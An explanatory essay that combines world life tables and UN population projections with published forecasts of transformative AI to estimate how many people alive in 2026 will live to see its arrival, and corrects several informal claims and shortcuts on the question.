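# How many people alive today will live to see transformative AI

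## The question and what it takes to answer it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The number of people alive today who will live to see it depends on their ages, death rates at each age, and the year it arrives, if it arrives at all. Demographers measure ages and death rates well, but the arrival year can only be forecast, and forecasters disagree by decades. Combining the demographic data with the forecasts is not hard, though few writers have done it.

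Many have made the claim that the calculation would test. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety, lists forecasts from surveys, forecasting groups and individuals, and concludes that "human-level AI is plausible within the lifetimes of most people alive today". A later version of the article, *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, has newer forecasts and the same sentence. Neither version contains an age distribution or a death rate. Both open with the stronger claim that experts think human-level AI is "likely to arrive in your lifetime", which can hardly be true for every reader, since some are 15 and some are 85. AISafety.info's *Does the importance of AI risk depend on caring about the long-term future?* comes closest to a calculation. It cites surveys giving more than a 50% chance of general AI before 2060 and places that date "within the expected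 lifetimes of most people alive today", but it gives no figure for those lifetimes.

Max Roser is more careful about whose lifetime he means. In *AI timelines* (Our World in Data, 2023), he describes three expert surveys in which more than half the respondents thought there was an even chance that human-level AI would exist by some point in the 2060s, "a time well within the lifetime of today's young people". He doesn't calculate survival rates, but for young people he hardly needs to. His wording is looser in *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, also in Our World in Data, where he writes that AI as intelligent as humans could arrive "in our, or our children's, lifetimes". This is a much weaker claim, because some of those children will be alive after 2100.

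Holden Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* instead gives probabilities by calendar year. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated in 2021 that transformative AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. His summary page, Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, addresses "the people living in this century" but doesn't estimate how many of them will survive to any date. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours made the step from century to lifetime in *This could be the most important century*, where it wrote that the chance that transformative AI and related technologies "arrive in our lifetimes is above 50%", without showing how it reached that figure. In the table of forecasts that Karnofsky compiled, the expert survey reaches 50% around 2060 and a model based on the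 computing power of the human brain reaches it around 2055. On either forecast, a reader who dies in 2050 has a less than even chance of seeing transformative AI, so the 80,000 Hours figure can't apply to that reader.

### Which AI?

The phrase "transformative AI" goes back to Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which defines it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky lists developments that would probably qualify. One is AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing some revolutionary technology. Another is AI that could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or over half its wages. He also allows for surveillance or autonomous weapons advanced enough to drive such a transition by themselves. Coefficient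 Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* was written to distinguish this very high bar from looser talk of a "4th industrial revolution".

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and high-level machine intelligence refer to levels of AI ability, but writers set those levels differently. AISafety.info describes AGI as AI with the general reasoning ability of humans, able to do the same tasks and jobs, at least those that don't require a body. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* sets the threshold at 90% of knowledge-work jobs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, uses the strictest common definition, under which high-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers who ran the survey told respondents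 to "think feasibility, not adoption".

Most forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, so people who want a date for transformative AI usually use one for AGI or high-level machine intelligence. That date could be too late because, as Karnofsky points out, AI that is superhuman in a few important sciences might transform the world without matching people at everything. It could also be too early, because a machine can be feasible for years before anyone builds enough of them to change how the world works.

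The wording of the question alone can shift the forecast by decades. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines could do every *task*, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. When they asked a different random subset of the researchers about every *occupation*, it reached 50% in 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ. The gap matters here because today's 30-year-olds will be about 51 in 2047, while nearly everyone now alive will be dead by 2116.

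### Life tables

A life table lists, for each age, the chance of dying before the next birthday and the number of people who survive to that age out of (usually) 100,000 births. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) lists 98,950 survivors at age 20 and 88,595 at age 60. Dividing the second number by the first gives a 20-year-old an 89.5% chance of reaching 60, which someone aged 20 in 2024 would do in 2064. Roser's remark about young people is therefore safe, at least in a country with American death rates.

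The hazard is the rate of dying at a given moment among those still alive, and it can be estimated from the same table. Between ages 20 and 25 the number of survivors falls from 98,950 to 98,541, an average hazard of about 0.08% a year. Between 80 and 85 it falls from 58,997 to 43,776, an average hazard of about 6% a year, or some 70 times higher. A group of old people therefore shrinks much faster than a group of young people, which hardly shrinks for decades.

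Arias and colleagues publish period tables, which apply one year's death rates to a whole life. In the 2024 table, a 40-year-old's death rate at 79 is the 2024 rate for 79-year-olds, even though that person will be 79 in 2063. A cohort table follows people born in the same year through the death rates they experience at each age. For anyone still alive, part of the table has to be projected, and Arias and colleagues note that this is already true for people born in 1970. The period table gives the 40-year-old a 61.2% chance of reaching 80. If death rates turned out 10% lower at every age from 40 to 80, a cohort table would give 64.3%.

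The survival curve of the present population, *G*(*t*), is the share of people alive on the starting date who are still alive *t* years later. It is the average of each age group's survival chance, weighted by the group's size. In a town made up of equal numbers of 20-year-olds and 65-year-olds, 97.5% of the younger group and 52.0% of the older group would survive 20 years at 2024 American death rates, so *G*(20) would be about 75%. The world's curve is calculated the same way across all ages, using each country's own death rates.

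### Arrival distributions and the formula

An arrival distribution assigns a probability to each possible arrival year, and some probability to "never". Karnofsky's three numbers give a rough distribution: 10% by 2036 (treating his "more than 10%" as exactly 10%), another 40% by 2060, about 17% more by 2100, and the remaining third for later or never. Most headlines give only a median date, which doesn't show how the probability is spread across the years.

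Surveys also build their forecasts from a few points. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them, and averaged the curves. A gamma distribution always reaches 100% eventually, so the fitted curves leave no room for "never", although Roser found a few experts in an earlier round of the survey who expected that. The respondents also answered on the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", so their forecasts exclude events such as a world war or a terrible pandemic, which might delay AI and would also kill many of the people waiting for it.

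Write *p*(*t*) for the chance that transformative AI arrives in year *t*, counting from now. Then

**expected share = Σ *p*(*t*) × *G*(*t*)**

or in words: for each year, multiply the chance that AI arrives in that year by the share of the present population still alive in it, and add up the results. Any chance of "never" adds nothing. Nor does a chance of arrival in 2150, barring a very large change in human longevity, so for this purpose a forecaster need not decide between the two. The expected share is also the chance that a living person picked at random will see the arrival.

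Multiplying the two terms assumes that the same survival curve holds whichever year transformative AI arrives. This is a simplification, because AI that isn't yet transformative might speed up medicine or make some catastrophe more likely. Death rates could then differ depending on whether transformative AI comes early or late.

### What "most people will see it" can mean

The sentence "most people alive today will see transformative AI" has at least three readings:

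- The expected share is above one half.
- It is more likely than not that over half of the present population will be alive at the arrival.
- A typical person has better than even odds of being alive at the arrival.

The expected share of people alive today who will live to see transformative AI can be above half even when the chance that most of them will see it is below half. Suppose transformative AI will arrive either at an early date, when 90% of the present population will still be alive, or at a late one, when 40% will be. Give the early date a 45% chance and the late date 55%. The expected share is then 0.45 × 90% + 0.55 × 40% = 62.5%. But most people will see the arrival only if it happens at the early date, which has a 45% chance.

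If everyone in this example has the same survival chances, each person has a 62.5% chance of seeing transformative AI, yet the likelier outcome is that most of them miss it. This is because everyone shares one arrival date, so the fraction who see it is either 90% or 40%, never 62.5%. If each person instead had a private AI with its own independent date, the outcomes would average out across billions of people, and very nearly 62.5% of them would see it.

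The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction, with the expected share below half and the other two above it. Suppose AI has a 55% chance of arriving on one particular date and otherwise never comes. The young are 60% of the population, and all of them will be alive on that date, along with half of the old. If AI comes, 80% of people see it, so the chance that a majority sees it is 55%. A typical person, who is young in this population, also has a 55% chance of seeing it. The expected share of people who see it is only 0.55 × 80% = 44%.

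Whether a majority is likely to see the arrival is the easiest of the three to check, because it depends only on the year in which *G*(*t*) drops to one half and the forecaster's probability that AI arrives before then. *G*(*t*) only falls, so more than half of the present population sees the arrival exactly when AI comes before that year. The claim therefore holds if the forecaster's probability is above 50%. AISafety.info's comparison of 2060 with "expected lifetimes" is an informal version of this test. The test does not determine the expected share, which depends on the whole arrival distribution, including how much of it lies beyond the lifespan of anyone alive today.

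Calculating a typical person's odds requires choosing a person, such as someone of median age, and replacing *G* in the formula with that person's own survival chances. The expected share is the average of everyone's individual odds, so it can be above one half while most people's odds are below it, or the reverse, as in the example with the young and the old.

### Alive for the arrival, and after it

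The calculation so far counts everyone alive on the arrival date, whether or not they live to see the effects. Roser observes that past technological transformations took generations. Someone who died at 90 in the first years of the industrial revolution saw very little of it. If the effects take another *d* years to reach most people, the curve to use is *G*(*t* + *d*), which gives a smaller share. Estimating *d* is a question about AI rather than demography. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gives at least even odds that, once transformative AI exists, the world will "soon afterward" be one in which humans as we know them are no longer the main force in events. That would make *d* short. It should be longer if the arrival date marks only technical feasibility, as in the survey by Grace and colleagues.

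Living to see transformative AI is also different from benefiting from it. Someone killed by an AI system in the month transformative AI appears still counts fully toward the expected share. Concern about such harm is common among the people who build these systems. In the survey, 68.3% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

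We can count beneficiaries by multiplying each year's term by *b*(*t*), the chance that someone alive when transformative AI arrives in year *t* gains from it. That chance may depend on the date. If extra years allow better safety work, for instance, a later arrival can benefit more people even though fewer live to see it. Using the two dates from before, if 90% of the present population is alive at the early date and each person has a 40% chance of gaining, 36% gain on average. If only 40% are alive at the late date but each has a 95% chance, 38% gain on average.

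## How many people alive now will be alive in a given year

The survival curve *G*(*t*) is the part of the calculation that doesn't depend on AI. The UN doesn't publish this curve, but *World Population Prospects 2024*, its latest set of population estimates and projections, contains the data needed to calculate it. The next edition should appear in July 2027, according to Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*.

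Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026) reproduces the UN's age groups for 1 July 2026, which makes that a convenient starting date. The groups add up to 8.30 billion people, of whom about 2.0 billion are under 15 and 0.88 billion are 65 or over. The median age is 31.1, and the mean, with everyone placed at the midpoint of their five-year group, is 34.3. The largest five-year group is the 10- to 14-year-olds, at 689 million. There are only 642 million children under five, because births fell from about 144 million in 2015 to 132 million in 2025.

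There are two ways to calculate *G*(*t*) from these ages. One is to apply death rates to the people at each age. The other is to take a projection of the population in a future year and remove everyone born after 2026.

### From ages and death rates

Let *N*(*x*) be the number of people now aged *x*, and *l*(*x*) the number in a life table who survive to age *x*. Someone aged *x* then has a chance *l*(*x* + *t*) / *l*(*x*) of living another *t* years, and

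***G*(*t*) = Σ *N*(*x*) × *l*(*x* + *t*) / *l*(*x*), divided by Σ *N*(*x*)**

The American life table from the first section overstates survival for the world as a whole. In it, 59% of newborns reach 80, compared with about 48% worldwide. The Gompertz-Makeham law is a fair substitute for a full world table. It divides the death rate into a part that is the same at every age and a part that grows exponentially with age. This estimate uses a constant part of 0.07% a year and a growing part that is 2.37% a year at age 70 and doubles with every eight years of age. A 78-year-old then has a death rate of about 4.8% a year. For a 30-year-old, the growing part has halved five times from its value at 70, and the total is 0.14% a year.

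The law does not fit small children, whose death rates fall with age, so they need a separate estimate. The estimate used here is that 3.6% of newborns die before the age of five, which is midway between the rates for 2015–2020 and 2025–2030 in the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2019, Volume II* (2019).

With these settings, 59 million people die in the first year, plus just under 5 million children below the age of five, compared with the UN's total of 63.6 million for 2026. Life expectancy at birth is 73.7 years, compared with the UN's 73.8. The results are close because the settings were chosen to make the law fit those two UN figures.

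The United Nations also expects death rates to go on falling, with world life expectancy reaching 77.4 years in 2054. Cutting every death rate by 0.9% a year gets there. After 2054 a cut of 0.7% a year is enough to bring life expectancy to 81.7 in the late 2090s, the level in the UN's 2019 edition. (Freezing death rates at their 2026 level would lower the share alive in 2050 by about two percentage points.)

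The sum for 2050, 24 years after the starting date, looks like this:

| Age in 2026 | People (millions) | Chance of being alive in 2050 | Survivors (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 2,666 | 97% | 2,594 |
| 20–39 | 2,435 | 93% | 2,264 |
| 40–59 | 1,941 | 73% | 1,409 |
| 60–79 | 1,086 | 25% | 271 |
| 80 and over | 174 | under 1% | 1 |
| Everyone | 8,301 | 79% | 6,539 |

*G*(24), the share of people alive today who will still be alive in 2050, is about 79%. More than 60% of people today are under 40, and most of them will live to 2050 under any assumption about medicine. The uncertain part of the total is how many of the three billion people now between 40 and 80 will survive until then.

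### From population projections

The second method calculates how many people alive in mid-2026 will still be alive in mid-2050 by subtracting everyone under 24 from the projected mid-2050 population. This works without a life table because the world as a whole has no migration (the UN's 2019 tables list it as zero), so anyone aged 24 or older in mid-2050 must have been alive in mid-2026.

Under the UN's medium projection, about 6.54 billion of the 8.30 billion people alive in 2026, or 79%, will still be alive in 2050. *Population Projections by Country to 2100* (Visic) gives the projected 2050 population as 9.66 billion. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024), which summarises the same UN edition, gives 2.613 billion people under 20 and 3.251 billion under 25 in that year. Interpolating between those two figures gives about 3.12 billion people under 24, who will have been born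 after 2026 and are therefore subtracted from the total.

The same subtraction works for 2030. The population is growing by a little under 70 million a year, which would take it to about 8.57 billion. Liu gives 645 million children under five in 2030, of whom about 516 million will be under four and so not yet born in mid-2026. Subtracting them leaves 8.05 billion, or 97% of the present population. The life-table method also gives 97%.

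The United Nations tables from 2019 give only broad age groups for 2075 and 2100, so the estimates for those years are rougher. Everyone alive now who survives to 2075 will be at least 49. The tables project 2.06 billion people aged 65 and over in that year and 5.14 billion aged 25 to 64, of whom perhaps 1.95 billion will be 49 or older. That makes about 4.01 billion survivors, or about 49% of the 8.26 billion people that the 2019 edition implied for 2026. In 2100 about 18% of the present population will still be alive, all aged at least 74.

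A large advantage of this method is that birth rates, the main source of disagreement about future population, cancel out of the subtraction. Visic gives the UN's low- and high-fertility scenarios for 2100 as 6.99 billion and 14.40 billion people. Both scenarios contain the same number of people over 74, because they differ only in how many babies are born from now on. Someone who distrusts UN population forecasts because of their fertility assumptions can still use them for *G*(*t*).

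Keyfitz (1987), in *The Demographic Discontinuity of the 1940s*, read the UN's age tables this way, shifting each row sideways so that every column followed the same people through time. The column for children born between 1945 and 1950 starts at 341 million in 1950, then drops to 317 million in 1955 and 312 million in 1960. Keyfitz warned that doing this with the projected part of the tables only recovers the assumptions that the UN's demographers put in. Likewise, the two methods here agree on 2050 partly because both contain the UN's assumptions about future death rates, so their agreement is evidence that the arithmetic is right, but not that the UN is right about mortality.

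The life-table method gives these values for the whole curve:

| Year | Age of the youngest survivors | Share of the present population still alive | Number alive (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4 | 97% | 8.05 |
| 2035 | 9 | 93% | 7.7 |
| 2040 | 14 | 89% | 7.35 |
| 2050 | 24 | 79% | 6.5 |
| 2060 | 34 | 68% | 5.6 |
| 2075 | 49 | 50% | 4.1 |
| 2100 | 74 | 19% | 1.6 |

*G*(*t*) falls to one half in 2074 or 2075, so transformative AI must arrive by then for most people alive today to see it.

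The present population shrinks by about 63 million people a year between 2026 and 2030, and by about 100 million a year between 2060 and 2075. Annual deaths rise, even though far fewer people are left by then, because the large generations born in the last few decades will be getting old. About four-fifths of those still alive in 2075 are under 30 today, and three-quarters of those still alive in 2100 are under 15 today.

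The table is more reliable for the earlier years. The United Nations forecasts 265 million people aged 80 or over by the mid-2030s, a figure that was not used to fit the death rates, and the life-table method gives about 272 million for 2035. For people over 65 in the late 2070s, the method gives about 2.3 billion, while the UN expects 2.2 billion. The life-table method therefore slightly overestimates how many old people survive, and the projection method's 49% for 2075 and 18% for 2100 are probably closer to what the UN's full tables imply.

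A likely reason is that one set of death rates is applied to every country. The world's death rate at 70 today depends heavily on countries with many 70-year-olds. According to figures in Visic, China has about 24% of the world's people aged 65 and over but only 10% of its children under 15, while Nigeria has under 1% of the older group and 5% of the children. A larger share of the 70-year-olds of 2075 will therefore live in countries where people now die younger. The UN avoids this problem by projecting each country separately and adding up the results.

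An error of one or two percentage points is small compared with the disagreement over when transformative AI will arrive. In the 2070s the survival curve drops by about 1.2 points a year, so moving the arrival date by two years changes the estimate more than switching from one method to the other.

### The people of 1950

The projection method can also be applied to a prediction whose date has passed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play his imitation game well enough to fool an average interrogator at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questions. The method can estimate how many of the people alive in 1950 were still alive in 2000.

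People alive in 1950 who were still alive in 2000 were at least 50 by then. The United Nations' *World Population Ageing 1950-2050* gives about 600 million people aged 60 or over around 2000. UN tables for that year give 422 million people aged 65 or over and 2,785 million aged 25 to 64, which suggests that roughly 500 million were in their fifties, if numbers fall steadily with age. Together, that makes about 1.1 billion survivors from a 1950 population of 2.54 billion, or 43%. (The UN has since lowered its estimate for 1950 to 2.49 billion, which makes it 44%.)

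Even if the machine had arrived when predicted, most people alive at the time of the prediction would not have lived to see it. Survival depended mostly on age. The two youngest groups in the tables Keyfitz used total about 611 million children under ten in 1950. About four in five of them lived to 2000, compared with fewer than a third of everyone older.

The share of the population that lives another fifty years rises from 43% or 44% to about 48% for people alive today. This increase seems surprisingly small at first, because world life expectancy at birth rose from 46.4 years in 1950 to 73.8 now, according to Statistics Times.

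There are two reasons for this. The first is that the population is older now, with a median age of 31 compared with 22 in 1950, and older people have fewer years left on average. The second is that life expectancy at birth in 1950 understated how long the people then alive would live. Over a fifth of newborns died before the age of five, which lowered the average, but most people alive were already older than that. Death rates then fell steeply during their lives, and by 2000 life expectancy had risen to 66.4 years. Calculating *G*(50) in 1950 from that year's death rates would therefore have given too low an answer.

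### Life expectancy minus age

Most people who need a number for remaining life subtract the average age from life expectancy at birth instead of building a survival curve. In a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) subtracts a median age of a little over 30 from a life expectancy of roughly 73 years, then rounds the result from about 43 to 40 "for simplicity".

An informal estimate from 2018 put average remaining life at 32.5 years, based on subtracting a world mean age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5. That mean age was too high. The UN's broad age groups for 2020 imply a mean of about 33, and the 2026 figure is still only 34.3. In the UN's 2019 projections, the median age doesn't reach 38 until after 2050. With a mean age of 33, the estimate would have been 37.5 years.

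Subtracting a person's age from life expectancy at birth gives the wrong number of remaining years, even when both inputs are exact. World life expectancy is 73.8 years, so this method gives a 70-year-old 3.8 more years and a 75-year-old less than zero. At 2026 death rates, a 70-year-old can expect to live about 14.7 more years.

Subtracting a person's age from 73.8 underestimates their remaining years because 73.8 is an average over everyone born, including the 30% or so who, at these death rates, die before 70. Someone who has reached 70 can expect to live to nearly 85. The same effect appears in the United Nations tables at age 65, where projected life expectancy for 2025–2030 is 17.7 more years, while the subtraction gives 8.8.

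Subtracting a person's age from life expectancy at birth underestimates how many years they have left, except for newborns, for whom it is exact by definition. The error is smaller for younger people because they have already survived fewer years of risk. At 2026 death rates, a 50-year-old has about 30 years left, but the subtraction gives 24. A 30-year-old has about 48 years left, but it gives 44.

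Averaged over the world's actual age distribution, people have about 45 years left to live at 2026 death rates, or about 48 if death rates fall as the UN expects. The shortcut gives 39.4 years with the correct mean age. Bostrom uses the median age instead, which is three years lower than the mean and so happens to cancel part of the error, but his rounding reintroduces it. His estimate of 40 years is five to eight years too low. He does say that remaining life may grow even without advanced AI, and he examines that possibility later in the paper.

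For the question of who lives to see AI, though, the shape of the survival curve matters more than the average. Bostrom's timing model uses a constant hazard, which would be 2.5% a year for an average of 40 years. At that rate, 90% of people alive now would be alive in 2030 and 55% in 2050, compared with 97% and 79% in the table above. A constant hazard makes deaths come too early because it gives a ten-year-old the same chance of dying this year as everyone else, and most of the world is young enough for that to matter. Correcting the average from 40 to 48 years while keeping the hazard constant would only raise the 2050 figure to 61%.

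### Years behind and years ahead

Demographers call a population stationary if its size, age structure and death rates stay constant. In a stationary population, mean age equals mean remaining life.

Suppose half of all people die on their 40th birthday and half on their 80th, and the same number of babies are born every year. Life expectancy at birth is 60. There are twice as many people at each age under 40 as at each age between 40 and 80, so two-thirds of the population is under 40. The mean age is 20 in the younger group and 60 in the older group, so the overall mean is 33.3.

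Half of the younger group will die at 40 and have 20 years left on average. The other half will die at 80 and have 60 years left on average, so the average for the whole younger group is 40 years. The older group has 20 years left on average. Since two-thirds of people are in the younger group and one-third are in the older group, mean remaining life is also 33.3 years.

The shortcut is wrong even here, giving 60 − 33.3 = 26.7 years. It would be right only if everyone died at the same age.

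The general proof is short. Let *l*(*x*) now be the fraction of newborns who survive to age *x*, and *e* the life expectancy at birth. In a stationary population the share of people at age *x* is *l*(*x*)/*e*, because every birth group started out the same size and has been thinned by the same death rates. The share of people older than *t* is therefore

**(1/*e*) ∫ *l*(*y*) d*y*, from *y* = *t* upwards.**

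To find who will still be alive in *t* years, multiply the share at each age by the chance of surviving that long, which is *l*(*x* + *t*)/*l*(*x*). The *l*(*x*) cancels, leaving

**(1/*e*) ∫ *l*(*x* + *t*) d*x*, from *x* = 0 upwards.**

The substitution *y* = *x* + *t* gives the first integral again, so in a stationary population *G*(*t*) is the share of people who are now older than *t*. If 30% of people are over 50, then 30% of those alive today will still be alive in 50 years. Since years lived and years remaining have the same distribution, they also have the same mean.

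Another way to see this is to pick a random moment in a person's life. That moment is as likely to be ten years after birth as ten years before death. This is true for lives of any length, so it is also true across a population with a mix of lifespans, provided the population isn't growing or shrinking.

A stationary population with the world's 2026 death rates would have a mean age of about 40, and so an average of about 40 years left to live, which happens to match Bostrom's figure. The real population is younger, with a mean age of 34.3 and an average of about 45 years left at the same death rates. The difference is larger for the share of people who will still be alive in 50 years. In a stationary population, that share would equal the share now over 50. About 26% of people are now over 50, but about 48% will be alive in 50 years.

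Population growth explains most of this. When births rise every year, recent birth groups are larger than the old ones ever were, so a larger share of people are young than in a stationary population. Annual births rose from 92 million in 1950 to about 144 million in 2015. Today's 80-year-olds are also few partly because death rates were much higher when they were children, and today's children will survive at higher rates. The expected fall in death rates from now on raises the average from 45 to 48 years.

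The United Nations attributes 79% of the population increase expected by 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, to the world's already youthful age structure, an effect it calls momentum. The population would keep growing for decades even if women had just enough children to replace themselves, because so many people haven't yet had their children and relatively few are at ages with high death rates.

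Population momentum is temporary. Births are already below their peak, and in the UN's 2019 projections growth stops by the end of the century, with a median age of about 42. On average, people alive in 2100 will have lived roughly as many years as they have left.

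## How mortality assumptions change the count

The survival curve in the last section assumes that death rates keep falling. If they stopped falling now, the share of today's population still alive in 2035 would barely change, but the share alive in 2075 would be five percentage points lower.

GeoRank, a statistics website, reproduces the UN's 2026 life table for the world, which can replace the Gompertz-Makeham law used earlier. With the same yearly improvement added, it gives the same baseline: 93% of people alive in 2035, 79% in 2050 and 50% in 2075. Other assumptions move those figures by this many percentage points:

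| Assumption | 2035 | 2050 | 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rates stay at 2026 levels | −0.2 | −1.6 | −5 |
| Death rates fall twice as fast as in the baseline | +0.2 | +1.6 | +5 |
| Everyone has American death rates of 2023, which never change | +0.8 | +0.6 | −2 |

The early figures hardly change because improvements in mortality take time to build up. After nine years of the baseline's 0.9% annual fall, death rates are only 8% lower, and most people alive today would survive those nine years even without that fall.

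Changing the mortality assumptions moves the year in which *G*(*t*) falls to one half by about four years in either direction. That year is 2074 or 2075 in the baseline, about 2071 if death rates stay where they are, and about 2079 if they fall twice as fast as in the baseline.

Doubling the projected improvement would only keep life expectancy rising at close to its recent pace. Population Education (2025), summarising the UN's figures, puts the rise since 1995 at 8 years and the further rise by 2054 at about 4. Doubling that further rise would take life expectancy to about 81 in 2054, a gain of 2.5 years per decade. The baseline therefore already includes a large slowdown. It is also only the middle of a range. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Methodology* (2024) describes the medium scenario as the mean of several thousand simulated paths and encourages users to look at the spread around it.

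### Will anyone's generation average 100?

The best-known recent evidence for a slowdown is *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025), which studies cohort life expectancy, the average age at death of everyone born in a given year, in 23 high-income countries. In the best-performing country, it rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. The Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly* puts the total rise at 18 years, from 62 to about 80. If that trend continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average.

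Most people born after 1938 are still alive, so Andrade and colleagues had to forecast their death rates. They used six methods. Four, including the UN's, forecast death rates for each calendar year, and the researchers then selected the rates that applied to each birth group at each age. The other two forecast rates for each birth group directly. In all six forecasts, life expectancy rises more slowly for people born between 1939 and 2000 than for those born earlier, by 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year in the best-performing country, and it doesn't reach 100 for any of those birth years.

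Past forecasts of this kind have tended to be too low, so Andrade and colleagues tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are already known. They couldn't test the UN's method this way. The average error for the best-performing country ranged from 0.36 to 2.37 years, depending on the method. The smallest error was 13% of the gap between that method's forecasts for later birth years and the old trend. For the standard Lee-Carter method, the error was 79% of the gap. Errors of this size are too small to explain the whole slowdown under any method tested, but they could explain most of it under Lee-Carter.

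The slowdown affects *G*(*t*) less than the study's headline suggests. In Switzerland, the study's worked example, 54% of the slowdown comes from deaths before the age of five and 70% from deaths before 20, because child mortality in rich countries is now too low to fall much further. Someone born in 1980 has already survived childhood, so this part of the slowdown doesn't affect whether they live to 2050. Only 5% of the slowdown comes from ages over 60, when most of the deaths that determine *G*(*t*) will happen. At those ages, the forecast gain is 0.09 years per birth year, down from 0.11.

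The UN's forecast is also one of the slowest of the six, at 0.23 years per birth year. The baseline already follows that forecast, so lowering the baseline because of this study would count the same slowdown twice.

Patricio and Baudisch (2026), in *Evidence on Slowing Progress in Longevity*, dispute that the leading countries have slowed at all. They studied yearly changes in the highest female life expectancy of any country since 1836, using a statistical model that separates changes in the average gain from changes in how much the gains vary. They found a 7% probability that the average had ever changed and a more than 99% probability that the variability had. On this reading, the record has seemed to flatten recently because its yearly gains have become small and regular, while the average gain has stayed at about 0.18 years per year.

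The same test on the last ten years alone gives a 1% probability that the average changed. This is weak evidence that it stayed the same, because a change would be hard to detect from ten yearly figures. The test is more convincing over the last fifty years, where the probability is 2%.

The two studies can both be right, since one follows birth groups and the other follows the record by calendar year. The second is more relevant to *G*(*t*), which depends on death rates in future calendar years at the ages people have then reached. If the whole world gained 0.18 years per year, *G* would be nearly one point higher than the baseline in 2050 and about two points higher in 2075.

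Patricio and Baudisch warn against using the record to forecast any one country. Countries behind the leaders can stall, or they can improve faster, as Japan did when it gained 0.37 years per year while catching up. Most people live in countries far behind the leaders, so the doubled improvement in the table seems more plausible than no improvement.

How long mortality improvements can continue is also disputed. *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (2026) describes broad agreement that further progress depends on whether medicine can slow ageing itself instead of treating one disease at a time.

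### Using American death rates for the world

A quick calculation is likely to use an American life table, because those are easy to find. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* gives death rates for 2023 by single year of age. Using American rather than worldwide death rates makes little difference for young adults. A 30-year-old has a 98.2% chance of reaching 40 at American rates and a 98.1% chance at worldwide rates. The difference is larger for older people. A 60-year-old has a 66% chance of reaching 80 at American rates and a 59% chance at worldwide rates.

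The American table, applied to the world's population, gives 79.4% alive in 2050 and 47.6% in 2075. Both are close to the baseline, but only because two errors partly cancel. American death rates are too low for the world, which adds about two points in 2050 and three in 2075 compared with frozen world rates. Freezing the rates subtracts 1.6 points in 2050 and five in 2075, because it leaves out future improvement. Correcting only one of the errors would usually make the estimate worse.

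### Rich and poor countries

Life expectancy at birth is 85.1 years in Japan and 55.0 in Nigeria, according to GeoRank. A 30-year gap suggests that Japanese people alive today are far more likely to see any distant event. But the median age is 50.2 in Japan and 18.3 in Nigeria, as Visic reports, and this difference in age makes up for the difference in lifespan:

| Country | Life expectancy at birth | Median age | Average years left |
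|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 85.1 | 50.2 | 39 |
| United States | 79.8 | 38.7 | 42 |
| India | 72.7 | 29.2 | 44 |
| Nigeria | 55.0 | 18.3 | 42 |

The last column is a rough estimate that assumes 2026 death rates. It combines each country's life expectancy at birth and at age 30 with the share of its population in broad age groups, so it could be wrong by a year or two. Even so, the average Nigerian seems to have at least as many years left as the average Japanese person.

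Current death rates show the same pattern. INED's *All countries*, a table from the French national institute for demographic research, gives 11.4 deaths per thousand people in Europe in 2026 and 7.5 in Africa. The African figure overstates how fast people alive on the starting date are dying, because about one in six of those deaths is of a baby under one, and most of those babies were born after that date.

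At any given age, though, people in poor countries still have a much lower life expectancy. A 30-year-old in Japan can expect to live to nearly 86, or until around 2082, while a 30-year-old in Nigeria can expect to live to 67, or until around 2063. If transformative AI arrives in 2070, only the first can expect to see it. The youth of poor countries matters most if it arrives early, because most of the people who die before then will be those who are already old. By 2075 most survivors will be people who are now under 30, and within that group a younger population no longer offsets the higher death rates in poor countries.

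### Pandemics, famines and wars

One percent of the present population is 83 million people, which is more than died of all causes in 2023. The World Health Organization (WHO) counted 61 million deaths that year, according to the news agency Report (2026).

Killing 83 million people today would not lower *G* by a full point in 2050, however, because some of them would have died before then anyway. The number of extra deaths it takes depends on the victims' ages. For a disaster in the next year or so, these are the deaths, in millions, that would lower *G* by one point in each year:

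| Who dies | 2035 | 2050 | 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in their early twenties | 85 | 87 | 105 |
| A random cross-section of the world | 90 | 105 | 165 |
| People of the ages at which deaths normally occur | 130 | 250 | 570 |

A war that killed young adults would lower the 2050 figure by more than twice as much as a disease that killed the same number of people at the usual ages of death.

COVID-19 was closer to the disease. World life expectancy fell from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 in 2021 on the UN's figures, which implies roughly 15 to 20 million extra deaths over the whole pandemic. A repeat would lower *G* by about 0.2 points at first and by less than 0.1 points in 2050. Death rates also recovered quickly. Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026) reports life expectancy of 73.3 years in 2023, compared with 73.4 in 2019. The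 WHO's estimates differ slightly from the UN's.

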